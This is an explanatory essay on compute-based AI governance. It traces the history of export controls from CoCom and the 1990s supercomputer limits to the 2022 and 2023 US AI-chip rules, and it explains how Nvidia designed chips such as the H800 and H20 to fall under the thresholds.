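# How Compute-Based AI Governance Can Fail: Fragmentation, Circumvention and Geopolitical Misuse

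## Controlling AI through chips and three ways it can fail

Compute-based AI governance is the attempt to control advanced artificial intelligence by controlling the chips and computing power ("compute") it needs. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union uses the amount of compute used to train a model to decide which developers have extra duties. Governments like the approach because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. But it can fail if states adopt incompatible rules, if the companies it restricts find another way to get the same compute, or if governments trade the controls for concessions unrelated to AI.

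### What the chips do and where they come from

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. In training, a developer passes huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Running the finished model, called inference, uses much the same arithmetic but leaves the weights unchanged. Most of the work consists of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel, and AI chips are designed to do many of them at once.

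A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than 300 years on one chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of these chips would take about 12 days if none ever had to wait for data. So anyone who wants to train a leading model needs thousands of chips, a fast network between them and a building with the power to run them.

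*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for governing compute, reports that the training compute of notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Developers paid for this because performance improves fairly predictably with more compute. Most AI computing, however, goes to inference, which means running trained models. A single answer takes little compute, but popular services produce billions of them. Estimates from around 2021 put inference at 60 per cent of Google's energy use for machine learning and 90 per cent of Amazon's workload. A shortage of chips therefore hampers the use of AI as well as its development, which a limit on training alone would not do.

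An AI chip passes through several countries before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them; Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, above 90 per cent. Its engineers depend on specialised design software from a handful of firms. TSMC, in Taiwan, then fabricates the chips, and in 2020 it held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the more advanced generations. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Other essential equipment comes from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron, as BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI, notes in its introduction to the subject. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies it with data quickly and that few firms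 can make. The finished chips go into servers and the servers into data centres. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business of renting those out, and most AI developers are tenants. (The market shares here date from 2020 to 2024. They give the shape of the industry better than its present state.)

### Why compute looked governable

Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute: regulators can detect it, deny people access to it and count it, and it comes from few suppliers.

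AI computing installations can be detected because they are so large. In 2024 a cluster of 20,000 H100s drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a large data centre could cost billions of dollars and needed permits and a grid connection. Satellites can find most such buildings but cannot show what the machines inside are computing. An owner with a strong motive could also put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

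Chips are excludable, meaning that access to them can be denied, because each chip is in one place and does one job at a time. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse a customer. Ideas are harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Counting chips is even easier than denying access to them, because they have published specifications and an inspector can add them up, whereas there is no good unit for measuring a research team's talent.

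Concentration of supply strengthens all the other properties, because a government that wants to track chips or restrict where they go has few companies to deal with. But this concentration may not last as the industry changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists only detectability, excludability and quantifiability as the properties that set compute apart, and treats the concentration of manufacturing as a temporary opportunity that is already shrinking.

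The case for governing AI through compute also establishes only that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or people, and compute could still be quite hard to control.

### Three gates

Compute gating means requiring a government's approval to access chips or to train AI models with more than a set amount of compute. Laws and proposals apply this requirement at three different points, each relying on different properties of compute.

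*Export controls* require a company to get permission before shipping a powerful chip, or a machine for making chips, to certain countries or buyers. They work only if the buyer cannot get the item elsewhere, so they depend on excludability and above all on concentration. They also depend on quantifiability, because officials have to specify which chips are too powerful. US rules do this mainly with a measure of speed called total processing performance. The main weakness is that officials who rely on export controls assume that, after a sale, they can tell who is using a chip and whether someone has moved it to a third country, but as Ansari observes, the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

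*Training thresholds* apply to the developer. If a training run exceeds a set total of FLOP, the developer must notify a regulator, test the model or report accidents, and some proposals would require a licence before training begins. These thresholds depend almost entirely on quantifiability, because they use compute as a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, the model will be. Concentration among chipmakers hardly matters. Detectability matters only if a developer does not report, and regulators have made little use of it so far. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures reported by developers, which they cannot independently verify.

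*Customer checks* take place at the data centre. The operator finds out who is renting its chips, as a bank must do with its depositors, and reports or refuses some customers. This depends on operators being able to refuse customers and being few enough to supervise. A customer refused by one operator can try others, or divide the work among several, so the checks are limited by how willing operators are to share information.

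The gates can be combined. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) tied customer checks to export permission. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The data centre's owner may also need a licence if it takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived.

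### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The chips at issue are mostly exported from Taiwan, not the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the regulations' scope, sets out in stages how American export law can still apply to them.

Everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign product is also covered if it contains enough controlled American content. The usual threshold is 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations under heavy US restrictions, and for some goods any amount counts. The foreign direct product rules reach furthest. They cover even a product with no American parts if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software,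 or if a plant made it with essential equipment that is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools and software, so a chip designed by a foreign firm, made by a Taiwanese firm and bought by a firm in a third country can need the US government's permission. As of April 2026, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips covered shipments to anywhere in the world.

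American officials have not relied on this long reach alone. In December 2024 they widened the foreign direct product rules and offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt matching controls, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Whether a shipment subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If it does need one, the exporter applies to BIS, which may start from a presumption of refusal, a presumption of approval, or neither. Officials can therefore tighten or loosen a control considerably without changing the list of restricted goods, which is useful both for security and in negotiations.

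The Entity List names foreign organisations, and some addresses, that BIS reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Anyone who wants to send them the goods specified in their entry needs a licence, even if other buyers in the same country can receive those goods freely. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides on additions and removals. The term "foreign policy interests" is broad enough to allow listings that have little to do with weapons. However, the list covers only those it names, so an unlisted company can buy goods that its listed partner cannot.

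### Two aims for the same tools

Some people want to control compute in order to slow a rival state. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes American policy since 2018 as an effort to sustain the US lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. Others want to make it possible to govern dangerous AI at all, whether by a national regulator that requires safety tests before a large training run or by rival states that need to check each other's compliance with an agreed limit. Several of the measures that Sastry and colleagues examine, such as an international register of AI chips, make most sense for this second purpose.

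The two aims call for different standards of success. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that export controls need only make competing so demanding that a patchwork of smuggled, modified and domestically made chips is not enough, which does not require a perfect embargo. A government applying that standard can tolerate a fair amount of leakage, but someone trying to prevent even one reckless training run cannot, because a single undeclared cluster may be enough to carry it out.

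A control can also serve one aim while damaging the other. Sastry and colleagues report a common worry that denying chips to China will lead it to build its own supply chain sooner. The United States would then have less power to withhold chips, and so would a future treaty body that relied on the same few suppliers. Defenders of the controls answer that China was pursuing independence long before October 2022, and its government did adopt a plan for world leadership in semiconductors in 2014. That is a good reason to doubt that the controls caused the effort, but it does not settle whether they sped it up.

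Verifying a joint limit also conflicts with trying to stay ahead, because states must tell each other, or an inspector, how many chips they have and where. A state whose main concern is its lead will regard that disclosure as helping spies.

### Fragmentation, circumvention and geopolitical misuse

*Fragmentation* is the division of control among jurisdictions whose rules differ, conflict or leave gaps. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden set a federal reporting threshold ten times higher in 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer could therefore face extra duties in the EU for a model that brings no extra federal duties in the United States.

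*Circumvention* is obtaining the controlled computing power, or the capability it gives, by a lawful or unlawful route around the control. By the mid-2020s, US rules barred Chinese companies from buying top AI chips. Renting the same chips from data centres in other countries still seemed to be legal, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now maintains that such rentals to Chinese companies have been unlawful since 2023. The rentals count as circumvention whether or not they were lawful, because they gave Chinese companies the controlled computing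 power.

*Geopolitical misuse* occurs when a government justifies a control on security or safety grounds but uses it for unrelated trade or political ends. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former US officials objected to bargaining over national security decisions in this way. Whether this case fits the definition is debatable, because arms manufacturers need those magnets and Washington could be said to have exchanged one security interest for another. Such disputes depend mostly on what counts as "unrelated", which people can disagree about even when they agree on all the facts.

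Any of these failures might be an accident. An agency can draft a rule badly or employ too few inspectors, and a better draft or a larger budget would fix that. A failure is structural if it follows from how the control is designed and returns, perhaps in a new form, after each fix. Both conditions are necessary, because a recurring problem may only come from an understaffed office repeating the same mistake, and a design flaw that one amendment removes for good is not structural.

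The properties that made compute attractive to govern also give some reason to expect structural problems. The few suppliers are spread across several countries, so a control that needs all of them requires several governments to agree and keep agreeing. The scarcity of suppliers also gives each of those governments bargaining power. And if officials restrict chips above a measured limit, designers can aim below it, as Nvidia did for its Chinese customers after 2022. But a structural failure may still be small. A gap in the controls that reopens after every fix may let through too few chips to matter to a government that only wants to stay ahead, so evidence that a failure recurs has to come with evidence of its size.

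## Computer export controls and the theory of chokepoints before 2022

The United States and its allies restricted computer exports to rival states for decades before they restricted AI chips. They struggled with mismatched rules, buyers who evaded the controls, and disputes over the controls' real purpose. Some of these cases are old enough that auditors and historians have studied how much difference each one made.

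### CoCom and the unanimity rule

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) started work in January 1950 with seven members, led by the United States. Most other NATO countries and Japan had joined by 1953. Members agreed not to sell listed goods to communist countries without the committee's permission. The lists included industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers. Members signed no treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that they had ever written their agreement down. At first, American aid gave members a reason to comply without a legal obligation. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

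A company that wanted to sell a listed item needed its government to ask CoCom for an exception, and a single member's objection could block the request. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. It also submitted 419 of the requests, probably because American firms led the world in computers. The low rejection rate is weak evidence of how strict the committee was, because governments often did not submit difficult cases.

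Unanimity also gave each member a veto over new restrictions. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed, while Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. Many Europeans suspected that the United States was really protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this suspicion might be quite unfounded, but it still damaged relations with the allies.

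Some of the computer cases offer better evidence of political motives. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French firm got the contract. West German officials complained that licences should not depend on the current human rights situation in the Soviet Union. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments, also lists Soviet human rights policies among the reasons Washington cancelled computer sales in this period. Whether that was misuse is arguable, because American law openly allowed export controls for foreign policy purposes, but the allies had joined CoCom to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc.

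### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

CoCom could not punish companies that broke its rules. Only national courts and ministries could, and they relied largely on what exporters told them. In April 1981 a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB agreed to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan for $17.4 million. The machines could cut smoother, and therefore quieter, submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case*, Japan's trade ministry was told that the machines were a different model, which CoCom's rules allowed, and were for a civilian plant.

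After the sale came to light, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the restricted countries for a year, and in March 1988 a court convicted the firm and two of its executives. The US Congress debated a ban on Toshiba's products. But the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba also said that a French company might have sold the Soviet Union similar machines first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, from September 1987. The affair shows that a false description could defeat the control, but it is unclear how much the Soviet navy gained.

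The case also involved machine tools rather than high-performance computers. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of successful covert acquisition of such computers during the Cold War, and judged the controls on them remarkably effective.

### Wassenaar

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members could not agree on which countries to restrict, and the committee ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. It has a wider membership than CoCom had, and its founding members included Russia, a former CoCom target. According to the Arrangement's own history, the first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off because members could not reach consensus. They finished the founding document that July.

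Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus what to put on the common control lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, explains that members tell each other about certain refusals within 60 days, but nothing stops one country from selling what another has just refused to sell. Under CoCom, a single objection could block a sale. Wassenaar members have no such veto over each other's exports, though a single objection can keep an item off the list.

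### Supercomputers and the MTOPS limits

The United States controlled supercomputer exports through a separate arrangement with Japan, the only other major producer. From 1984 the two governments coordinated exports of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS accounted for the length of the numbers a computer worked with, as total processing performance does for AI chips today. In 1993 the United States proposed raising the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept no more than 1,500.

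In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, much as the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would do for AI chips in 2025. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2, which included most of Latin America, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 consisted of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The administration banned almost all sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. The limits rose quickly:

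| Date | What the limit applied to | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Supercomputers, as agreed with Japan | 195 |
| February 1994 | Supercomputers, as agreed with Japan | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | Tier 3 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military |
| July 1999 | Tier 3 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | Tier 3 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | Tier 3 | 28,000 for all buyers |
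| January 2001 | Tier 3 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Tier 3 | 190,000 |

The last figure is almost a thousand times the first. Officials raised the limits to keep up with the market. When they chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, they expected ordinary eight-processor machines to reach 26,000 within months. The 2002 limit matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004 a typical new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, many office machines would have needed a licence for export to China.

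In 1995, Goodman and colleagues argued that limiting the speed of exported computers makes sense only if important military tasks require fast computers, hostile countries are able to carry out those tasks, and governments can keep the computers from them. The third condition sets a lower bound on the limit, because restricting machines that anyone can get is pointless. The first sets an upper bound at the speed the tasks require. If the lower bound passes the upper one, no useful limit exists. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Significant groups of military uses began at about 7,000 and 10,000, so there was still room for a limit, but they expected the lower bound to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. Three years later, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up from the same Stanford centre, CISAC,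 found controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

Buyers could also do without a fast machine, because users had begun linking slower, ordinary computers into clusters that worked on parts of a problem simultaneously. *Export Controls* (2000), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the newest limit for China. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Clusters were harder to run than single machines, and some problems could not be split up, so a limit on individual supercomputers might still have hindered a few military uses. GAO nevertheless concluded that the control system was ineffective because it controlled machines individually.

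GAO also found MTOPS outdated because it did not account for how fast a processor could fetch data from memory or how quickly machines could exchange results. Commerce's advisers had considered three replacements, including simply counting processors, but none solved the problem of clusters. Another idea was to fit exported computers with remote monitoring, but officials told GAO that this would need the buyer's cooperation and still would not show what a computer was being used for.

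GAO also criticized the government for never properly working out what it was trying to prevent. The president's August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers below the new limit. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect common measure was better than none, but in 2001 CSIS proposed abolishing the computer controls altogether.

Some buyers broke the rules. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a Sun computer that a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in 1997, and 16 IBM computers that turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The Sun machine went back to the United States, and Russia eventually moved the IBMs to a commercial computing centre. Congress responded to worries about such sales by requiring checks on exported computers after delivery. In January 2002 inspectors had a backlog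 of about 700 checks, some of them for machines that were no longer advanced enough to control. Clusters mattered more to the control system than these breaches did, because enforcement could not stop a country from linking computers that it had bought legally.

### Weaponised interdependence

The supercomputer controls weakened as more suppliers became able to provide equivalent computing power. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, examine the opposite case, where much of the world depends on a few suppliers or intermediaries. In their theory, newcomers tend to join whatever already has the most users, as a bank joins the payment system that other banks use, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A state can exploit a hub if it has effective legal authority over the hub and the domestic institutions to use that authority, such as an agency that can order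 a company to hand over records or drop a customer.

The state can then watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny an adversary access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their two cases is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. In the second case, the internet, American agencies were well equipped to watch traffic, but domestic norms and institutions made the government less able to cut foreigners off.

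Surveillance through a hub can continue for years without the target's knowledge, whereas a cut-off is public, ends the supply of information, and gives other users a reason to leave. Leaving a dominant network is expensive, and New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* identifies these exit costs as a source of the hub's power. But each cut-off makes staying look riskier to the target and to anyone who might be next. Eventually a slower or more expensive alternative may be worth building, and every user who joins it makes it more attractive to others. Overusing cut-offs can therefore weaken the hub's power.

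The Cold War record only partly supports this. The pipe embargo led the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe, but four decades of CoCom restrictions did not produce a competitive Soviet computer industry. After the Soviet collapse, Western observers could see how far behind it was. Central planning surely explains some of that gap, so it is hard to attribute all of it to the controls. Still, a targeted country can have strong reasons to build an alternative and be unable to, and its chances depend on how hard the product is to make.

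Other scholars have questioned how much a state's position in a network explains. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, Farrell and Newman, 2020) collects several responses. Michael Mastanduno's chapter examines national security as a reason why states weaponise their position at all, and Stacie Goddard's examines how interdependence gives leverage to states that want to change the existing order. Weaker states can also act together. Victor Cha proposes "collective resilience", in which allies respond jointly to economic coercion against any one of them (USC Center on Public Diplomacy). If several countries each hold something the others need, a state that controls a hub may face retaliation, as the United States did when China held back rare earth magnets in 2025.

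The theory also fits chips less well than it fits banking. SWIFT handles every message on its network, but a chipmaker may learn nothing more about a chip after selling it, so chips work better as a chokepoint than as a panopticon. A target that wants to stop relying on foreign chips has to master some of the world's most difficult manufacturing, which takes more than persuading other users to switch networks.

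### How AI chips differ from 1990s computers

Goodman and colleagues judged whether a government could control a computer partly by its size, how many units existed, how many firms made it and how many channels it was sold through. Personal computers were practically uncontrollable by all four measures. AI chips are more promising targets for control, mainly because few companies can make them, whereas manufacturers all over the world produced the parts for a 1990s cluster.

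The installations are also much larger now. One of the clusters that GAO pictured in 2000 belonged to Clemson University and consisted of ordinary computers. A large AI cluster needs so much power that it is difficult to hide. The chips are still small enough to carry, so the size of a cluster helps inspectors find data centres more than it helps customs officers find shipments.

Growth in demand may be the most important difference. Many military tasks of the 1990s needed a roughly fixed amount of computing. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, and by the end of the decade mass-market processors were about four times as powerful. From 1996 to 2002 the limit for Chinese civilian buyers rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. AI training compute, doubling every six months, would grow about 4,000-fold in six years. A developer that obtains enough chips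 for one leading model will soon need many more for the next, so a control can keep hindering it even after some chips get through. But a developer that needs only a fixed level of computing power can wait for uncontrolled hardware to catch up, much as a weapons designer could in the 1990s.

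## Chips designed to fit under the limit, 2022–2024

The supercomputer limits of the 1990s did not account for how quickly machines could exchange results. The first U.S. performance limits for AI chips, set in October 2022, covered both a chip's processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China, and BIS rewrote the rule a year later.

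### The rule of October 2022

BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or a computer containing one, with a presumption of refusal in most cases. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and help from Americans in making advanced chips in China. In January 2023 BIS added Macau, because buyers there might pass chips on to the mainland.

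The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) aimed to limit China's use of advanced computing for surveillance, intelligence gathering and modernising its military, including its nuclear weapons. The bureau also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which breaks down the barriers between civilian and military industry, made it hard to tell which products would end up in weapons. A control limited to known military uses would therefore miss too much.

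Officials meant the chip control to be narrow. In a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered complaints that it was too broad by describing a "scalpel approach" that interfered with trade as little as possible. A narrow control needs a threshold, and companies may sell chips that fall below it.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip was above the line only if it met both of these conditions:

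- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked with, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up all its connections in both directions.

BIS later named the first measure total processing performance (TPP). Bit length matters because chips process shorter numbers faster. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result. BIS uses the manufacturer's highest advertised speed, excluding the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

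Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore barely met both conditions, while the newer H100 met them easily. The connection test did not count data moving between a chip and its memory, so it did not limit memory speed.

### The A800 and H800

The limit covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It reduced connection speed, which hurt its customers less. The A800 is an A100 with its connections cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 is an H100 with its connections cut from 900 to 400. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips inside as basically identical to the originals. The H800 is also slower with 64-bit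 numbers, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI.

BIS had blocked an even easier workaround by counting any connection speed that a chip could be programmed to reach. Nvidia therefore could not get under the limit just by changing a setting that the buyer would change back.

In training, each chip in a cluster works on part of the job and regularly exchanges results with the others. A slow connection delays the job only when a chip has to wait for it. Suppose a cluster of A100s spends a tenth of its time waiting for transfers. With A800s, each transfer takes one and a half times as long, so the whole job takes 5 per cent longer. If a cluster of H100s spent the same share of its time waiting, switching to H800s would make the job take 12.5 per cent longer. The one-tenth share is invented, and the real share varies between jobs, but the example shows how a large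 cut in connection speed can cause a small loss overall.

Engineers can reduce the loss further by dividing the work so that less data has to move, or by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly used a few thousand H800s and made up for their slower connections with such techniques, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It based this assessment on public reporting, comments on the 2022 rule and intelligence.

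### The October 2023 rewrite

The new rule, which BIS released on 17 October 2023, dropped the connection test, as the National Law Review notes. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its connection to other chips. Nvidia could therefore no longer avoid the requirement by slowing that connection, as it had with the A800 and H800.

Under a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could still have replaced one large chip with several smaller ones that each fell under the limit. BIS therefore added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

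If a manufacturer divided an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold. But the area would shrink proportionally, so each chip would keep the A100's density of about 6.0. The 2023 rule restricts any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three would need licences. Dividing the A100 into four would give each chip a TPP of 1,248, which falls outside the rule, but the buyer would have to house and connect four times as many chips.

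The rule sorts data-centre chips into two tiers:

- *Upper tier:* a TPP of at least 4,800 at any density, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- *Lower tier:* a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licences for upper-tier chips going to China. Lower-tier chips could go without a licence if the exporter notified BIS first and no agency objected within 25 days. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) confirmed that computers containing these chips needed the same notice. The rule did not cover chips made for gaming and other uses outside data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, and those above that threshold qualified for the notification procedure.

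BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to countries in three groups, including the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam but not close American partners. BIS presumed approval for most of the new destinations, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

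### How the H20 stayed legal

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the upper limit and just under 2,400, where the lower tier begins for chips of modest density. Nvidia built the H20 on the H100's large 814-square-millimetre chip but removed most of the arithmetic speed, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

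At that density, the H20 also falls below the 3.2 threshold of the other lower-tier test. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance onto a smaller chip, of 740 square millimetres or less, the density would have reached 3.2 and the company would have had to notify BIS before selling it to China. A manufacturer can therefore comply by using more silicon than the performance requires, although large chips are expensive to make.

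Nvidia designed two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, for the same market. The table shows how both rules apply to all of these products, using Nvidia's figures for speed and area.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Restricted in 2022 | Restricted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
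| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No | No |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | No | No |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | No | No |

Each of the last three chips falls just below a different threshold, very likely because Nvidia designed them that way. The H20 is 1.3 per cent below the TPP limit of 2,400. The L20 has a TPP above 1,600 but avoids control because its density is slightly under 3.2. The L2 is dense enough for the lower tier, but its TPP is just under 1,600.

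### Why a slow chip can still run models well

Neither rule counted the speed of a chip's memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each weight. A chip serving a single user therefore spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

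Take a model with 70 billion weights that each occupy one byte. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them all and less than half a millisecond for the arithmetic, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second. An H100 can produce at most 48. The H20 comes out 19 per cent ahead even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. (The example ignores other data that the chip has to read, such as its record of the conversation so far.)

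The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once, because a chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In the same example, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at almost 300. A busy service would get far more work out of the H100. Reading a long question also favours the H100, because the chip processes many tokens together.

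Other companies have also designed inference chips around memory. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qualcomm's AI200, an inference-only card with 768 gigabytes of memory, roughly ten times as much as an H100. Qualcomm chose a cheaper and slower kind of memory than HBM, expecting inference to need capacity more than memory speed. A limit on arithmetic speed does not cover memory capacity or memory speed.

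American controls on HBM, which began in 2024, did not fix this because they exempted memory already packaged with a processor. The H20 remained legal to export until the US government banned it in 2025, then allowed it again later that year.

### What a fixed limit can achieve

A manufacturer with many Chinese customers will want to sell them the best chip the law allows. If the limit is a published number, the manufacturer's engineers know exactly how good that chip can be. Officials can lower the number, as BIS did in 2023, but the engineers can then design for the new one.

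If BIS had judged every chip individually, companies would have found it harder to design chips to fit under the limit, but exporters would have struggled to know what they could sell. Some already found the rules hard to follow, and one commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. The notification procedure was a compromise that let officials examine chips near the upper limit without requiring a licence for all of them. Nvidia avoided this procedure by designing the H20 to fall below the lower tier.

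The 2023 limits also missed chips suited to inference because they were based on arithmetic speed. That is a reasonable test of whether a chip is useful for training advanced AI, which BIS wanted the limits to cover. But many of the uses that worried officials in 2022, such as surveillance and faster military decisions, involve inference. Lowering the TPP limit far enough to cover chips suited to inference would also cover many less powerful chips, whereas a limit on memory speed would address the gap directly.

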